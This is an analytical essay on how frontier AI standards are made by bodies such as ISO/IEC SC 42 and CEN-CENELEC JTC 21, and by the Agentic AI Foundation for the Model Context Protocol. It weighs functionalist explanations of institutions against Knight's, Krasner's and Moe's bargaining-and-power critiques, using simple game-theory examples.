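# Power and mutual gain in standard-setting for frontier AI: whether Knight's and Moe's critique of functionalism holds, and who gains from the rules

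## What AI standards bodies are and what they decide

Standards for artificial intelligence (AI) are written documents that set out how to build, test or manage AI systems. Committees of experts draft them, and many of the experts work for technology companies. The firms that build the most capable models are best able to write the standards, because they employ the people who know how the models behave and can pay staff to sit on committees for years. Yet the standards will bind these same firms. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (Lewis, Lasek-Markey et al., 2025) reports that large multinationals supply most of the participants in European standards development, while small firms, charities and academics find it hard to keep up. The new European standards support the AI Act, which must regulate those multinationals. The paper takes these claims about participation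 from earlier scholarship and does not count who attended, so it gives good grounds for concern but does not show how large the imbalance is.

Excluding the companies would not easily solve the problem, because a committee without inside knowledge of frontier models may well write a test that measures the wrong thing.

### The main terms

A standard is a documented specification, test method or management procedure for common and repeated use. The two largest international standards bodies, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), use a narrower definition. Roberts and Ziosi report in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* that, under this definition, the document must also rest on consensus, be approved by a recognised body and aim at "the optimum degree of order in a given context". This excludes the guidance that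 groups of companies publish by themselves, of which there is a lot on frontier AI. The definition also assumes that some degree of order is best for everyone concerned, which critics of standard-setting more or less deny.

A standards body is an organisation, public or private, that writes standards by an agreed procedure. Certification is a separate activity in which an outside auditor checks an organisation or product against a standard and attests in writing that it complies. ISO and IEC write standards but do not certify organisations or products.

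A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. An evaluation regime is the set of rules on who tests those models, which tests they use, what access they get, and what follows from the results. Two regimes can use the same test but give different parties control over it. One might let the developer run the test and keep the result, while another has a government institute run it before release, with the power to hold the model back.

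### The bodies

ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 is the international subcommittee for AI standards. ISO and IEC run it jointly, and its voting members are national standards bodies. According to ISO, it dates from 2017, the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) provides its secretariat, and Wael Diab chairs it until the end of 2027.

SC 42's European counterpart is CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, a joint committee of two European standards organisations. According to iTeh Standards' *CEN/CLC/JTC 21*, its work is meant to underpin "primarily EU legislation, policies, principles, and values". It may adopt SC 42's texts. A Luxembourg government sheet on Portail Qualité lists 18 published standards and 35 in development.

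The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, within the Department of Commerce. It tests models under voluntary agreements with developers and promotes American interests in AI standards work. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. The UK AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is a government body that tests frontier models and researches their risks.

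The Frontier Model Forum is an industry association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. It is not a standards body in ISO's sense, but Roberts and Ziosi observe that publications from such industry groups and from the government institutes often serve much the same purpose as formal standards. American AI companies also plan to set up a self-regulatory authority.

### Four kinds of rule

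The word "standard" covers rules that require very different kinds of decisions. One kind, the protocol, lets systems connect. The usual comparison is railway gauge, since trains cannot run from one line onto another unless both have the same track width. ISO/IEC 19941, for example, deals with moving data and applications between cloud services. Roberts and Ziosi found little demand for such standards in advanced AI, because one company's model seldom has to work with another's. AI agents, which work by calling outside software, have increased that demand, and Anthropic's 2024 Model Context Protocol is a standard way to connect them to it.

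A measurement method specifies how to obtain a number. ISO lists a draft, ISO/IEC 4213, on measuring performance in tasks such as classification and recommendation. The choice of measure can matter a great deal. If one patient in a hundred has a disease, a program that labels every patient healthy is 99 per cent accurate but misses every case.

A management procedure sets out how an organisation should run itself. The leading example is ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, published as *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023). Its contents include the scope of the system, the commitment of the leadership and the adoption of an AI policy. According to ANSI's *Speaking the Same AI Language Starts with Standardization* (2022), SC 42 began the standard partly so that outside auditors could certify companies. A certificate is therefore much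 stronger evidence about how a company organises its work than about how dangerous its models are.

Standards can also set a limit on acceptable risk, beyond which a developer must not release a model or continue training it. Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards for Frontier AI Safety*, gives safety thresholds for frontier models as an example of standards that reflect the "risk appetite and values" of like-minded countries. Fort sorts standards into five categories by purpose, from terminology to networking, but gives limits no category of their own. This is understandable because a limit is formally just a test with a pass mark, although choosing the pass mark is difficult.

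Suppose that beginners complete 20 per cent of the steps in a dangerous laboratory procedure without a model's help and 30 per cent with it. A good experiment can establish that ten-point gap, but not whether it is too large. That depends on how much danger to strangers is tolerable for the sake of a useful product, and the developer and its customers get most of the benefit while everybody bears the danger. Railway gauge looks technical by contrast, because both railways want the trains to run and anyone can see whether they do. The railways can still quarrel over the cost of conversion, since the owner whose track already has the chosen width pays nothing, but they agree on the aim.

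Formal standards bodies handle this last kind of rule badly, and to some extent they know it. Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 AI standards experts, using fairness in language models as their case, and found that the international bodies struggle to govern value-laden issues. They conclude that the bodies should keep to well-established problems and leave the newest technical ones to more agile partners. Fairness is only one issue, and they do not claim that it is representative. Still, Lewis and colleagues found something similar in the bodies' documents, where ISO/IEC and the European bodies confine ethics and fundamental rights to technical reports that contain no requirements. EN 18274, a recent European standard on AI ethicists, is a partial exception because it is a full standard, but it covers the competence that an ethicist must have. If the formal bodies avoid setting limits, developers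 and governments set them elsewhere, often through the tests they choose and the thresholds they attach to them.

### From proposal to publication

ISO/IEC 42001 shows how a standard is developed, though SC 42 wrote it under earlier rules. ISO (2026) announced a single new edition of the ISO/IEC Directives, the rulebook for drafting, which took effect on 5 October 2026 and replaced a separate supplement for JTC 1. The broad sequence of steps is the same, and the committee powers described here are those under the new edition.

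The process starts with a proposal. Under the ISO/IEC Directives (2026), this can come from a national standards body, a committee or its secretariat, the central management, or a non-profit organisation with the highest grade of liaison status. A company cannot propose a standard itself, so it has to persuade one of these to do so. The proposer nominates the project leader and should provide a first draft, or at least an outline, and so gets to frame the subject first.

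Framing ISO/IEC 42001 took a year. SC 42 set up an advisory group on the idea in October 2019, approved a study justifying it in April 2020 and approved the project in October 2020 (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024). Today a new project needs approval from two-thirds of the participating members (P-members) that vote. P-members are the national bodies that commit to taking an active part. At least four or five of them, depending on the committee's size, must also promise experts. A vote against the project counts only if it comes with a written reason. The original scope is also hard to widen later, because that takes another two-thirds vote.

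A working group then drafts the text. National bodies appoint most of its experts, who act in a personal capacity and do not represent their countries. Employers often pay for the experts' time and travel. The United States Studies Centre's *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* (2024) describes a hypothetical American company with specialists in Los Angeles, London, Frankfurt, Singapore and Sydney, which could fund people in several national delegations at once. It is hard to say how often this happens because the available data group participants by country, not by employer.

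Inside the group, a convenor runs the meetings, and the project leader manages the draft and normally leads discussion of it. The committee may add a project editor, who must follow the group's instructions and has no formal power to decide the content. Whoever drafts the text probably still has some influence, because the others have to argue for changes to existing wording. These posts do not necessarily go to people from the chair's country. In October 2020 SC 42 reappointed nine editors for eleven projects, and according to ISO/IEC JTC 1 they came from Britain, Germany, India, France, Japan and China, with no American among them.

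When the working group agrees on a draft, it goes to the whole committee for comment. The chair has no vote and must set national loyalties aside, but gains real power at this stage by judging whether there is consensus. Under ISO/IEC rules, consensus means that no sustained opposition on a substantial issue remains from "any important part of the concerned interests", so it does not require unanimity. The committee's leaders decide case by case which interests count as important. They must hear sustained opposition and try in good faith to resolve it, but they may record it and proceed. The losing side can appeal. The chair can also skip this stage if the working group already agrees and the text would not suffer.

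The next stage is the enquiry, a 12-week vote by all the national bodies, each of which first consults within its own country. In Britain, the public could read the draft of 42001 and comment on it until 2 January 2023 with a free British Standards Institution account, according to a notice on the AI Standards Hub. ISO describes such comments as the basis of the national vote. The national body still has to turn them into a single position, which gives a well-staffed company another chance to influence the outcome.

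The draft passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from P-members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. Abstentions and votes against that lack technical comments are not counted. Suppose 30 P-members vote, 21 for and 9 against. The 70 per cent in favour meets the first condition, but the draft fails because 30 per cent are against. It would pass if ten national bodies from outside the committee also voted yes, because 9 votes out of 40 is 22.5 per cent. It would also pass if four of the nine objectors gave no technical comments, because the vote would then be 21 to 5, with 19 per cent against. A country that opposes a draft because it thinks the rule unjust therefore has to put its objection in technical terms, or its vote may not be counted.

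After the enquiry, the working group reviews the comments and revises the text. If it makes no technical changes, the standard goes straight to publication. Otherwise, the national bodies have six weeks to vote on a final draft under the same two conditions, and nobody can change its technical content at that stage. The final draft of 42001 is dated 22 September 2023, and ISO/IEC (2023) published the 51-page standard on 18 December.

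Opponents who cannot win a vote might still stop a project by delaying it. A project now lapses automatically if it has not reached the final vote within 36 months, unless it gets a single extension of up to a year. 42001 took about 35 months to go from project approval to final draft.

Speeding up the process gives more influence to whoever wrote the enquiry draft. CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided, as an exceptional and temporary measure, that JTC 21 may skip the final vote on AI standards if the enquiry result is favourable. Comments from the enquiry are then left for the next version. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each finished standard against the AI Act before the standard can gain legal effect.

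### Two questions

A description of formal powers does not show who used them, or whether the text would have been different without them. Functionalist theorists explain the design of the rules by a problem that everyone in the committee shared. The political scientists Jack Knight and Terry Moe, in different ways, explain it by the power of some members to get the version they preferred.

The other question is who gains from the rules, including people who had no part in writing them. Answering one question does not answer the other, because a dominant company might push through a rule that makes everyone safer, and a committee that sincerely tries to solve a common problem can still put most of the cost on firms too small to send a representative.

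## The functionalist account: institutions as solutions to shared problems

A functional explanation accounts for something by its effects. Companies drill for oil because they expect it to pay, so the later profit explains the investment. In *After Hegemony*, Keohane (1984) applied this reasoning to international regimes, which are the principles, rules and procedures by which governments manage matters such as trade or money. Keohane asked why self-interested governments, with no world government above them, make such rules and mostly keep them. He concluded that they expect the rules to make possible agreements that would otherwise fail.

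### Why good bargains fail

Keohane inverted an argument by the economist Ronald Coase. Suppose soot from a paint factory dirties the washing at a laundry. The laundry could move its drying indoors for $20,000, or the factory could stop the soot for $10,000. Even if the law allows the factory to pollute, the laundry can pay it $15,000 to stop, and each comes out $5,000 ahead. Coase's result requires clear legal rights, full information and costless bargaining, and governments have none of these. Some bargains that would help everybody therefore fail, which gives governments a reason to build institutions that make bargaining easier.

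Information is the most important of the three for Keohane, who borrowed an example from the economist George Akerlof. The seller of a used car knows whether it is sound and the buyer does not, so the buyer offers less, and owners of good cars decline to sell. A dealer with a good reputation solves the problem. Governments have similar doubts about whether a partner will keep its word, and a regime gives them criteria for judging one another and regular meetings at which to do it. Buyers of AI are in much the same position. A hospital cannot easily tell a careful developer from a careless one, so the careful one struggles to charge more for being careful. A certificate could reassure the hospital as the dealer's reputation reassures the car buyer, if the auditor is honest and the standard covers what the hospital worries about.

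Regimes also save effort, because governments that have settled the general rules need not renegotiate them for each new question. And they make a government's reputation depend on whether it keeps the rules. When a government breaks a rule, everyone shares the harm from the bad precedent, but only the offender's reputation suffers, which makes its next agreement harder to reach. Keohane therefore expected governments to obey many rules even when, on a single issue, they would gain by breaking them.

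The same reasoning spread to domestic politics. Moe's *Power and Political Institutions* criticises this school but summarises it fairly, including Barry Weingast and William Marshall's explanation of committees in the US Congress. Each member wants bills that help the home district, but needs the votes of colleagues who want something else and may go back on a deal. Committees with fixed subjects and the power to block bills make these deals dependable. Moe quotes Weingast's general view: "The essence of institutions is to enforce mutually beneficial exchange and cooperation."

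In *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (2001), Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal tried to explain why institutions differ so much. They offered 16 conjectures linking the problems states face to the rules they choose. One is that states centralise more when they cannot see how others behave. In one of the models behind this conjecture, by Paul Milgrom, Douglass North and Weingast, a "law merchant" records how traders have behaved, informs their prospective partners and awards damages, so a trader who cheats one stranger loses business with the rest.

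Another conjecture is that members that contribute more should get more control, because the others grant it to keep them in, as the founders of the United Nations did with permanent seats on the Security Council. Functionalists can therefore accept that large frontier AI companies have more say than small ones, which they regard as a concession the others find worth making.

### The argument step by step

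Put together, the theory runs as follows:

1. Several parties could each do better by acting together than by acting separately.
2. They pursue their own interests and can roughly foresee what different rules would bring about.
3. Without rules they fail to act together, because they know too little about each other, because bargaining costs too much or because cheating pays.
4. An institution can remove the obstacle for less than the gain is worth.
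5. The parties therefore create one, and choose rules that suit the obstacle.
6. Once it exists, no member does better by leaving or breaking the rules, and a replacement would be expensive to build, so the institution lasts.

The last step explains why Keohane thought regimes were easier to maintain than to create. American dominance helped set up the postwar trade and monetary regimes, but they could survive its decline.

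### Two developers and two test formats

The theory works best in a game of pure coordination. Suppose two developers each choose a format, A or B, for reporting test results. Each gets a payoff of 3 if the formats match, since customers can then compare the results, and 0 if they don't.

| | Second developer chooses A | Second developer chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **First developer chooses A** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
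| **First developer chooses B** | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

Let *p* be the probability the first developer assigns to the second choosing A. Choosing A is then worth 3*p* on average and choosing B is worth 3(1 − *p*), so A is better whenever *p* is above one half. A published standard only has to lead each developer to expect that the other will probably follow it. After that, no inspectors or fines are needed, because a developer that switches alone falls from 3 to 0. The same is true of a standard that specifies B.

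In this game, two developers who choose by tossing coins match half the time and average 1.5 each. An agreed standard gives each of them 3, so each should be willing to pay up to 1.5 for a standards body that picks a format, and neither cares which format it picks.

Keohane's numbers for the prisoners' dilemma fit well when a safety test costs money and a rival could quietly skip it. Each developer gets 3 if both run the test and 2 if neither does. If only one runs it, that developer gets 1 and the other gets 4. In a single round, each developer scores higher by skipping the test, whatever the other does. Suppose instead that the game goes on indefinitely and that a developer, once cheated, never runs the test again. Cheating then gains 1 today and loses 1 in every later round. If a point in the next round is worth *d* today, the later losses add up to *d*/(1 − *d*). This is more than the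 gain when *d* is above one half, so cooperation can survive, but only among developers that care enough about the future.

Koremenos and colleagues measure how hard an agreement is to enforce by the lowest value of *d* that will sustain it. In the format game that value is zero, because a player who switches alone gains nothing, even today. They give technical standards as their example of agreements with no enforcement problem. This is right for a file format but not for a limit on acceptable risk, because a developer might well profit by ignoring the limit.

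The equal payoffs also matter, because if format A suited one developer better, both would still want to match but would disagree over which format to use. Jack Knight's theory begins with this conflict. The table also leaves out the public. Format A could omit a danger that B would reveal, and the two developers would be just as content with it.

### What the theory implies for AI

If the functionalists are right, standards should appear first where agreement helps everyone and cheating helps nobody, as with shared vocabulary and connections between systems. Costly safety duties should come later and need outside pressure. Roberts and Ziosi make a similar distinction, using four categories from the political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal: standards that connect technologies, simplify transactions, limit harm to others, or reduce friction between different countries' laws. Companies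 write connection standards with little prompting, but standards against harm usually require pressure from regulators, customers or public opinion.

The record fits this order only in part. Fort reported in 2024 that the formal bodies had begun with terminology and were moving on to management procedures, with more work still to do on testing and interfaces. Standards for vocabulary therefore came early, as expected, but standards for interfaces came late. A functionalist can reply that there was little to connect until AI agents began to call outside software. This reply is fair because we can tell when agents arrived without looking at the protocols. If the protocols were the only evidence that they were needed, the reply would be circular.

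Koremenos and colleagues expect agreements on standards to have open membership, since everyone benefits when more people use them, and expect smaller membership where parties can gain by cheating. The international subcommittee for AI standards, SC 42, is open, with 45 participating countries and 25 observers by Roberts and Ziosi's count. But their interviewees described several frontier developers, including OpenAI, as largely absent from the formal bodies. They suggested a functionalist explanation. A language model works without an ISO standard on fairness, so a company gains little by learning the procedures, which one interviewee thought would take a newcomer more than 18 months. The technology companies that interviewees found influential in the committees are therefore not always the ones building the most capable models.

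On the functionalist account, experts should dominate standard-setting because, when everyone agrees on the aim, only engineering questions remain and nobody gains by hiding what they know. Mueller and Yoo (2025) make the current version of this case in *Taking Standards Seriously*. They prefer private standards to government regulation of AI because the people closest to the technology write them, standards can compete, and shared specifications lower the cost of doing business. They also concede that the people with the most expertise often have interests that differ from the public's. This complicates their case, because a committee full of company engineers is consistent both with everyone sharing a problem and with companies using their knowledge to get their way. A better test is whether the engineers' control shrinks when the subject moves from formats to limits on risk.

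Fort's 2024 proposal aimed to get the expertise while relying less on the companies. Government AI safety institutes had technical staff, contacts abroad and the ability to bring domestic experts together, so they could contribute knowledge to international standards. Fort matched groups of countries to tasks. A group of like-minded governments would lack legitimacy but be quick and expert, which suited it to safety thresholds. A group including both the United States and China could work on plans for responding to incidents. A global group would be slow and less expert but widely accepted, which made it better for interfaces. This is rational design in practice, with membership chosen to fit the problem, though the ratings of each group's speed, expertise and legitimacy are Fort's judgements rather than measurements.

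Little seems to have come of it by 2025, when Roberts and Ziosi found that links between the institutes and the formal bodies appeared weak. They still wanted the institutes and industry groups such as MLCommons, which writes AI benchmarks, to work out how to test the newest models, because ISO standards take 18 to 36 months. Keohane's theory accepts that useful institutions can go unbuilt, because building them is itself a collective problem. That is reasonable, but it means that a missing institution hardly counts against the theory.

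### A protocol for AI agents

Agent protocols are the case that best fits the functionalist account. Suppose ten AI applications each need to use 50 outside services, such as calendars and databases. Without a common protocol, programmers might have to write 500 connectors. With a common protocol, each application and each service implements it once, for 60 implementations in total. Everyone gains, and a company that invents its own protocol mostly cuts itself off from the other applications and services.

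Anthropic has handed its 2024 Model Context Protocol (MCP) to the Agentic AI Foundation, a body within the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source software projects. The Agentic AI Foundation has a governing board and a technical committee, and its *Projects* page also lists Agent2Agent, a protocol through which agents on different platforms exchange tasks. According to the Agentic AI Foundation (2026), it launched in December 2025 and had 305 member organisations by 22 October 2026. The newest included the Chinese company Ant Group, the Royal Bank of Canada and the Gates Foundation. Such open membership is what functionalist theory leads us to expect. But membership is tiered, and the number of members does not show who decides what goes into a protocol.

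The foundation is also growing in scope. *Agentic AI Foundation adds four more open-source AI tools* (Deutscher, 2026) reports the latest additions. Keohane would have expected this growth, since each new subject takes less effort to handle once the meetings and procedures exist.

The dates fit the theory less well. Developers could adopt MCP for about a year before the foundation existed, so nobody needed the foundation to settle on a format. Mueller and Yoo point out that one firm's design can become a standard because the market accepts it, as happened with CUDA, Nvidia's platform for computing on its chips. A plausible functional explanation is that the foundation may have solved a later problem. Competitors had reason to fear that Anthropic would change the protocol to suit itself, and giving up sole control was a way to reassure them. Anthropic probably also gained when its competitors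 built on a design that its own engineers knew best.

Revisions to the standard give the foundation another coordination problem to solve. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* describes the version of 28 July 2026 as a break with the earlier standard, especially for services that run across many servers. Suppose two companies each get a payoff of 3 if both use the old version, 4 if both use the new one and 0 if they use different versions. Both want to switch, but a company that switches alone drops from 3 to 0. They can avoid this by switching on the same date, which someone has to announce.

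### From benefit to cause

Even if the foundation benefits all its members, the benefit may not be why it exists. Keohane acknowledged this problem. Property rights help people coordinate under capitalism, but this does not refute Marx or Rousseau, who thought that people had invented them to exploit others. Keohane saw two ways to establish that an institution exists because of its benefits. One is to show that the founders were rational and designed the institution for the effects it later had. The other is to show that institutions die out if they fail to provide the benefits, as unprofitable firms do. States rarely disappear, so Keohane relied on the founders' foresight.

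Proposals and minutes from the time of founding are therefore better evidence than later benefits. ANSI has stated that SC 42 began its management standard, ISO/IEC 42001, partly so that auditors could certify companies. This is roughly the right kind of evidence, but ANSI runs the subcommittee's secretariat and published the statement in 2022, well after the project began. Other motives are also possible. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees remarked that to some standards-makers "everything looks like a nail", which suggests that an existing committee may take up a subject because its members want work. Even good evidence of foresight would not show that the chosen design was the best available, as Keohane also accepted.

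Koremenos and colleagues reply that, over the long haul, states gain from the institutions they take part in, "or else they will abandon them". This argument does not depend on anyone's motives, and it is stronger for standards than for most institutions because users can drop a standard far more easily than a country can disappear. Roberts and Ziosi recall that ISO tried to write standards for the internet but had little success because engineers and companies backed newer organisations such as the Internet Engineering Task Force.

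However, an institution's survival is not enough to support this reply. In the example of the two developers, if format B gave each only 1 when they match, while A still gave each 3, two developers already using B would be stuck with it. Neither would switch alone, because it would then get 0 instead of 1, so B would survive although both would prefer A. Keohane recognised this too, and wrote that regimes can persist even when every member would like somewhat different rules, because the effort already put into the old ones makes them easier to keep.

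Whether members stay also depends on their alternatives, which a powerful member can make worse. During and just after the Second World War, the United States controlled the level of Britain's financial reserves and increased its own control over Middle Eastern oil. Both measures gave Britain more to lose by resisting American plans for the postwar economy. Britain chose to join, but even some who agreed to the terms thought them burdensome but necessary. Keohane also stressed that a regime can please all its members while harming outsiders, who have no membership to give up.

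Koremenos and colleagues give an example of members abandoning an institution that served them badly. The World Intellectual Property Organization was the obvious place to make rules on patents, but the countries that produce most patents moved the issue to the World Trade Organization, where enforcement was stronger. The move was rational and solved a problem for the countries that made it, but countries that mostly pay to use other people's patents had less reason to want stronger enforcement.

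## Knight: institutions as results of bargaining over shares

Countries that own many patents and countries that mostly pay for them may all prefer agreed rules to none, but they want different rules. Jack Knight's *Institutions and Social Conflict* (1992) is about this kind of disagreement. Knight argues that people who make rules mostly want a larger share for themselves. They bargain, the side with the advantage usually gets its way, and the rule that settles the bargain stays in force. The online essay *Rational choice institutionalism* quotes the book's central claim, that institutions are "the by-product of substantive conflicts over the distributions inherent in social outcomes".

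Knight (1992) grants in the book's *Conclusion* that without institutions we would lose most of what we gain from acting together. Knight disagrees with the standard theories about what explains the content of institutions. In the fifth chapter, *The Spontaneous Emergence of Social Institutions*, Knight complains that these theories mention conflicts of interest but then concentrate on how self-interested actions add up to something good for everybody.

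Suppose one rule would give two companies 4 and 1, and another would give them 3 and 3. The second rule produces more in total, but the first company would get less under it and so will not propose it. Knight concludes that self-interested people do not choose a more efficient rule when it would leave them worse off. A follower of Coase would answer that the second company could offer the first 1.5 to accept the better rule, leaving them with 4.5 and 1.5, which both prefer to 4 and 1. This works if the second company can afford the payment and the first trusts it to pay. *‘Whatever Is, Is Right’?*, a 2006 lecture on pre-industrial Europe, gives Knight some historical support. It concludes that distributional conflict explains the period's core economic institutions better than efficiency does.

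### Two developers who want different standards

Suppose now that the two developers choosing a format for test results must pick between standard A, which resembles the first developer's existing reports, and standard B, which resembles the second's. The developer whose familiar format is chosen saves the cost of changing.

| | Second developer chooses A | Second developer chooses B |
|---|---|---|
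| **First developer chooses A** | 4, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **First developer chooses B** | 0, 0 | 2, 4 |

Both still want to match, and either standard produces a total of 6. The need for a common format explains why they would adopt one, but not why they would choose A over B.

Holding out for its preferred standard is risky for each developer. If the first developer chooses A with probability *p*, the second expects 2*p* from A and 4(1 − *p*) from B, and these are equal when *p* is two-thirds. The game therefore has an equilibrium in which each developer chooses its preferred standard two times out of three. They then choose the same standard only four times out of nine and average 1.33 each, less than the 2 that each would get if both adopted the standard it likes less.

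The first developer would get its preferred format, A, if the second believed that it would never adopt B. Announcing this achieves little, because the second can just as easily announce that it will never adopt A. The announcement becomes believable if the first developer has a good alternative to a shared format. Suppose it has so many customers that it earns 3 even when the formats differ, while the second still earns nothing. The first now earns more with A whatever the second does (4 rather than 3 if the second chooses A, and 3 rather than 2 if the second chooses B). Knowing this, the second chooses A and earns 2 rather than 0. It is better off than it would be without a standard, even though the first developer got the format it wanted.

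Knight's theory generalises this advantage. The anthropologist Jean Ensminger and Knight restated it in *Changing Social Norms* (1997), where they expect people with fewer or worse alternatives to give way to the demands of people with better ones. They measure bargaining power by the resources each side owns. Others are also less likely to punish a rich party for breaking an existing rule, which leaves it freer to start a new one.

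### Dividing a joint gain

Most bargains allow more than two outcomes. Suppose two companies can produce 6 together and must agree how to divide it. The mathematician John Nash proposed the division that maximises the product of the companies' gains over their breakdown values, which are what they get if the talks fail. When the companies can divide the total in any way they like, each gets its breakdown value plus half of what remains of the total after subtracting both breakdown values.

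| Breakdown values | Left to split | Final shares |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 6 | 3 and 3 |
| 3 and 0 | 3 | 4.5 and 1.5 |
| 0 and −3 | 9 | 4.5 and 1.5 |

In the middle row, each company gains 1.5 by cooperating, so the inequality comes entirely from what each could get without the other. Whether the inequality is fair depends on how the first company came by its 3, which may have been by building a better product or by buying up its rivals.

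The last row gives the same shares for a different reason. The first company's alternative is no better than before, but the second would now lose 3 if the talks failed. A company can therefore improve its terms as much by damaging the other side's alternative as by improving its own.

The Nash solution is an illustration, not Knight's own model. It describes one bargain between two parties, while Knight mainly wanted to explain how a rule for a whole community emerges from many separate bargains.

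### Informal and formal institutions

Knight's fifth chapter deals with informal institutions, which nobody has to design. Suppose a large AI company asks each of its suppliers to report test results in format A. Each supplier agrees because it needs the contract, then uses A for other customers because its staff already know it. Eventually a new firm adopts A because everybody expects it. Ensminger and Knight describe how norms emerge in much this way. They add that only an advantage common to many bargains will produce a norm, so one unusually clever negotiator is not enough.

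Kingston and Caballero (2008), in *Comparing Theories of Institutional Change*, contrast Knight's account with theories of collective choice. The economist Gary Libecap, for example, studied groups that lobby and bargain over a single set of property rights for everybody. In Knight's account, people bargain in individual transactions, and a common rule may emerge without anyone having voted for it.

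The sixth chapter, *Stability and Change*, turns to formal institutions. An informal rule lasts only while enough people find it in their interest to follow it. People create formal rules on top of informal ones to stabilise or change them, or to cover a subject that has no informal rule. An outside authority punishes people who break the formal rules. Knight considers the rules for making collective decisions the most important formal rules because they affect who wins later conflicts.

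The insurance market at Lloyd's of London went through both stages. Kingston and Caballero recount that merchants and underwriters began meeting in Lloyd's coffee-house in the early 1700s and had almost no formal structure for half a century. When they did write rules, they mostly recorded what they were already doing. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol followed a similar path in less time, as developers adopted it before a foundation took it over.

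An ISO standard fits each chapter only in part. A committee writes it by formal procedure, but ISO does not punish companies that ignore it, so they comply for their own reasons unless a law or a contract obliges them to. Companies can therefore bargain twice, first over the text and later over whether to use it. A small country's standards body can have real influence on the text because it has a vote, but a company with millions of users matters far more when companies decide whether to adopt the standard.

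### Krasner and the communications regimes

The political scientist Stephen Krasner applied a similar argument to governments in a 1991 article, "Global Communications and National Power: Life on the Pareto Frontier". The Pareto frontier is the set of agreements under which no party can gain without another losing. In the game of the two developers, standards A and B are both on the frontier, and a failure to match is not. Keohane had asked how governments reach the frontier. Krasner thought that in communications the harder question was which point on it they would choose, and that national power determined the choice.

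Krasner compared four subjects, including the division of the radio spectrum and telecommunications. Governments created regimes for these two because no government could settle them alone. For example, two transmitters on the same frequency interfere with each other, so even a powerful country needs others to stay off its frequencies. The principles and rules of both regimes later changed as national power shifted.

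By contrast, no regime formed for radio broadcasting across borders or for remote sensing, the observation of the earth from satellites. Power was very unequal in both, and governments disagreed about the basic principles. A country that can already broadcast or photograph as it likes has little reason to sign an agreement that limits it.

Power therefore affects whether an institution exists, as well as its terms. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees described several frontier developers as absent from the formal standards bodies, and power may help explain why. A developer that can sell its model without an ISO standard is in roughly the same position as a country with its own satellites. But a company without unusual power might also stay away, because the procedures take so long to learn.

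Krasner thought that conflicts over terms were more common than problems of cheating. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), the political scientist James Fearon argues instead that almost any serious agreement involves both, because governments must first settle the terms and then make sure that everyone keeps them. AI developers could likewise argue for years over what a safety test should cover and still have to worry afterwards that a rival was not carrying it out properly.

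### Moe's objection

Terry Moe wants a theory that also covers institutions imposed on people who end up worse off, which he thinks Knight and Krasner both neglect. He complains that Knight's book says little about the formal institutions of government and that its bargaining is almost always over gains, "with no one losing". In Krasner's account, powerful countries take more of the benefit, but every country that cooperates still benefits. Moe doubts that a framework designed for voluntary bargains can provide the theory he wants.

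The examples above support the complaint. The second developer would sign to get 2 instead of 0, and the weaker company to get 1.5 instead of 0, even though both might reasonably resent the terms.

One of Knight's two replies is that "bargaining" can mean more than haggling. Ensminger and Knight use it for any process that starts from a conflict of interest and tends to favour the side with the advantage, and they explicitly include physical violence and war. The arithmetic allows for losses too. If the first company could reduce the second's breakdown value from 0 to −8, there would be 14 to split, and the shares would be 7 and −1. The second company would sign to avoid losing 8, although it was better off before the threat. Moe mentions in a note that one could define power as the ability to change what others get if they refuse.

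The other reply is a case from Kenya, where Ensminger spent 43 months among the Orma, cattle herders in the north-east who traditionally shared their grazing land. In the early 1960s, elders of the families who had settled around the village of Wayu closed a small area to other herds in the wet season. They gradually extended the ban, and by 1985 it covered a large area all year round. The settled families grew from a third of the population in 1980 to two-thirds in 1987. The local chief used his police to arrest trespassers. Nomads could keep access by settling, but cattle in the settled area gave at most half as much milk.

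Ensminger and Knight call the nomads "clear losers", so the theory can describe people who lose. They acknowledge that bargaining power does not explain the whole case, because competition from Somali herders also strengthened the argument for restricting access. The case also partly supports Moe, who accuses Knight of neglecting how a winning majority uses public authority, because the nomads' losses became hardest to escape once the police enforced the ban. Moe's objection therefore seems right about the emphasis of the 1992 book, but too strong as a claim about what a bargaining theory can explain.

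### Can functionalists absorb Knight?

Distribution should be easy to add to a functionalist model, and Fearon has more or less done so. In his model, two governments first choose between two deals, one favouring each government. They then play a repeated prisoners' dilemma in which the deal determines the payoffs. Both prefer either deal to none, so a functionalist can accept every assumption.

Governments that care about the future keep agreements more readily, but they also have more reason to hold out for good terms, since they will live with them for longer. This can delay the start of cooperation, which is awkward for Keohane.

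The political scientist Oran Young gave functionalists a reason to expect milder conflict over shares. As Hasenclever, Mayer and Rittberger (1996) explain in *Interests, Power, Knowledge*, Young thought that governments negotiate behind a "veil of uncertainty". Because they do not know what position they will be in years later, and institutions are hard to change, they have reason to prefer rules they could tolerate in any position. An AI developer that leads today might want a neutral test in case it falls behind. This argument is plausible for general procedures but less plausible for a particular test when each developer can run a draft on its own models and see how they score.

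Functionalists have a harder time explaining why people may reject a change that would increase the total to be shared. The economists Lutz-Alexander Busch and Abhinay Muthoo offer an explanation in *Power and Inefficient Institutions* (2025). In one of their examples, a landlord refuses to redistribute land, although smaller farms would produce more, because the villagers would then depend less on the landlord for work and credit.

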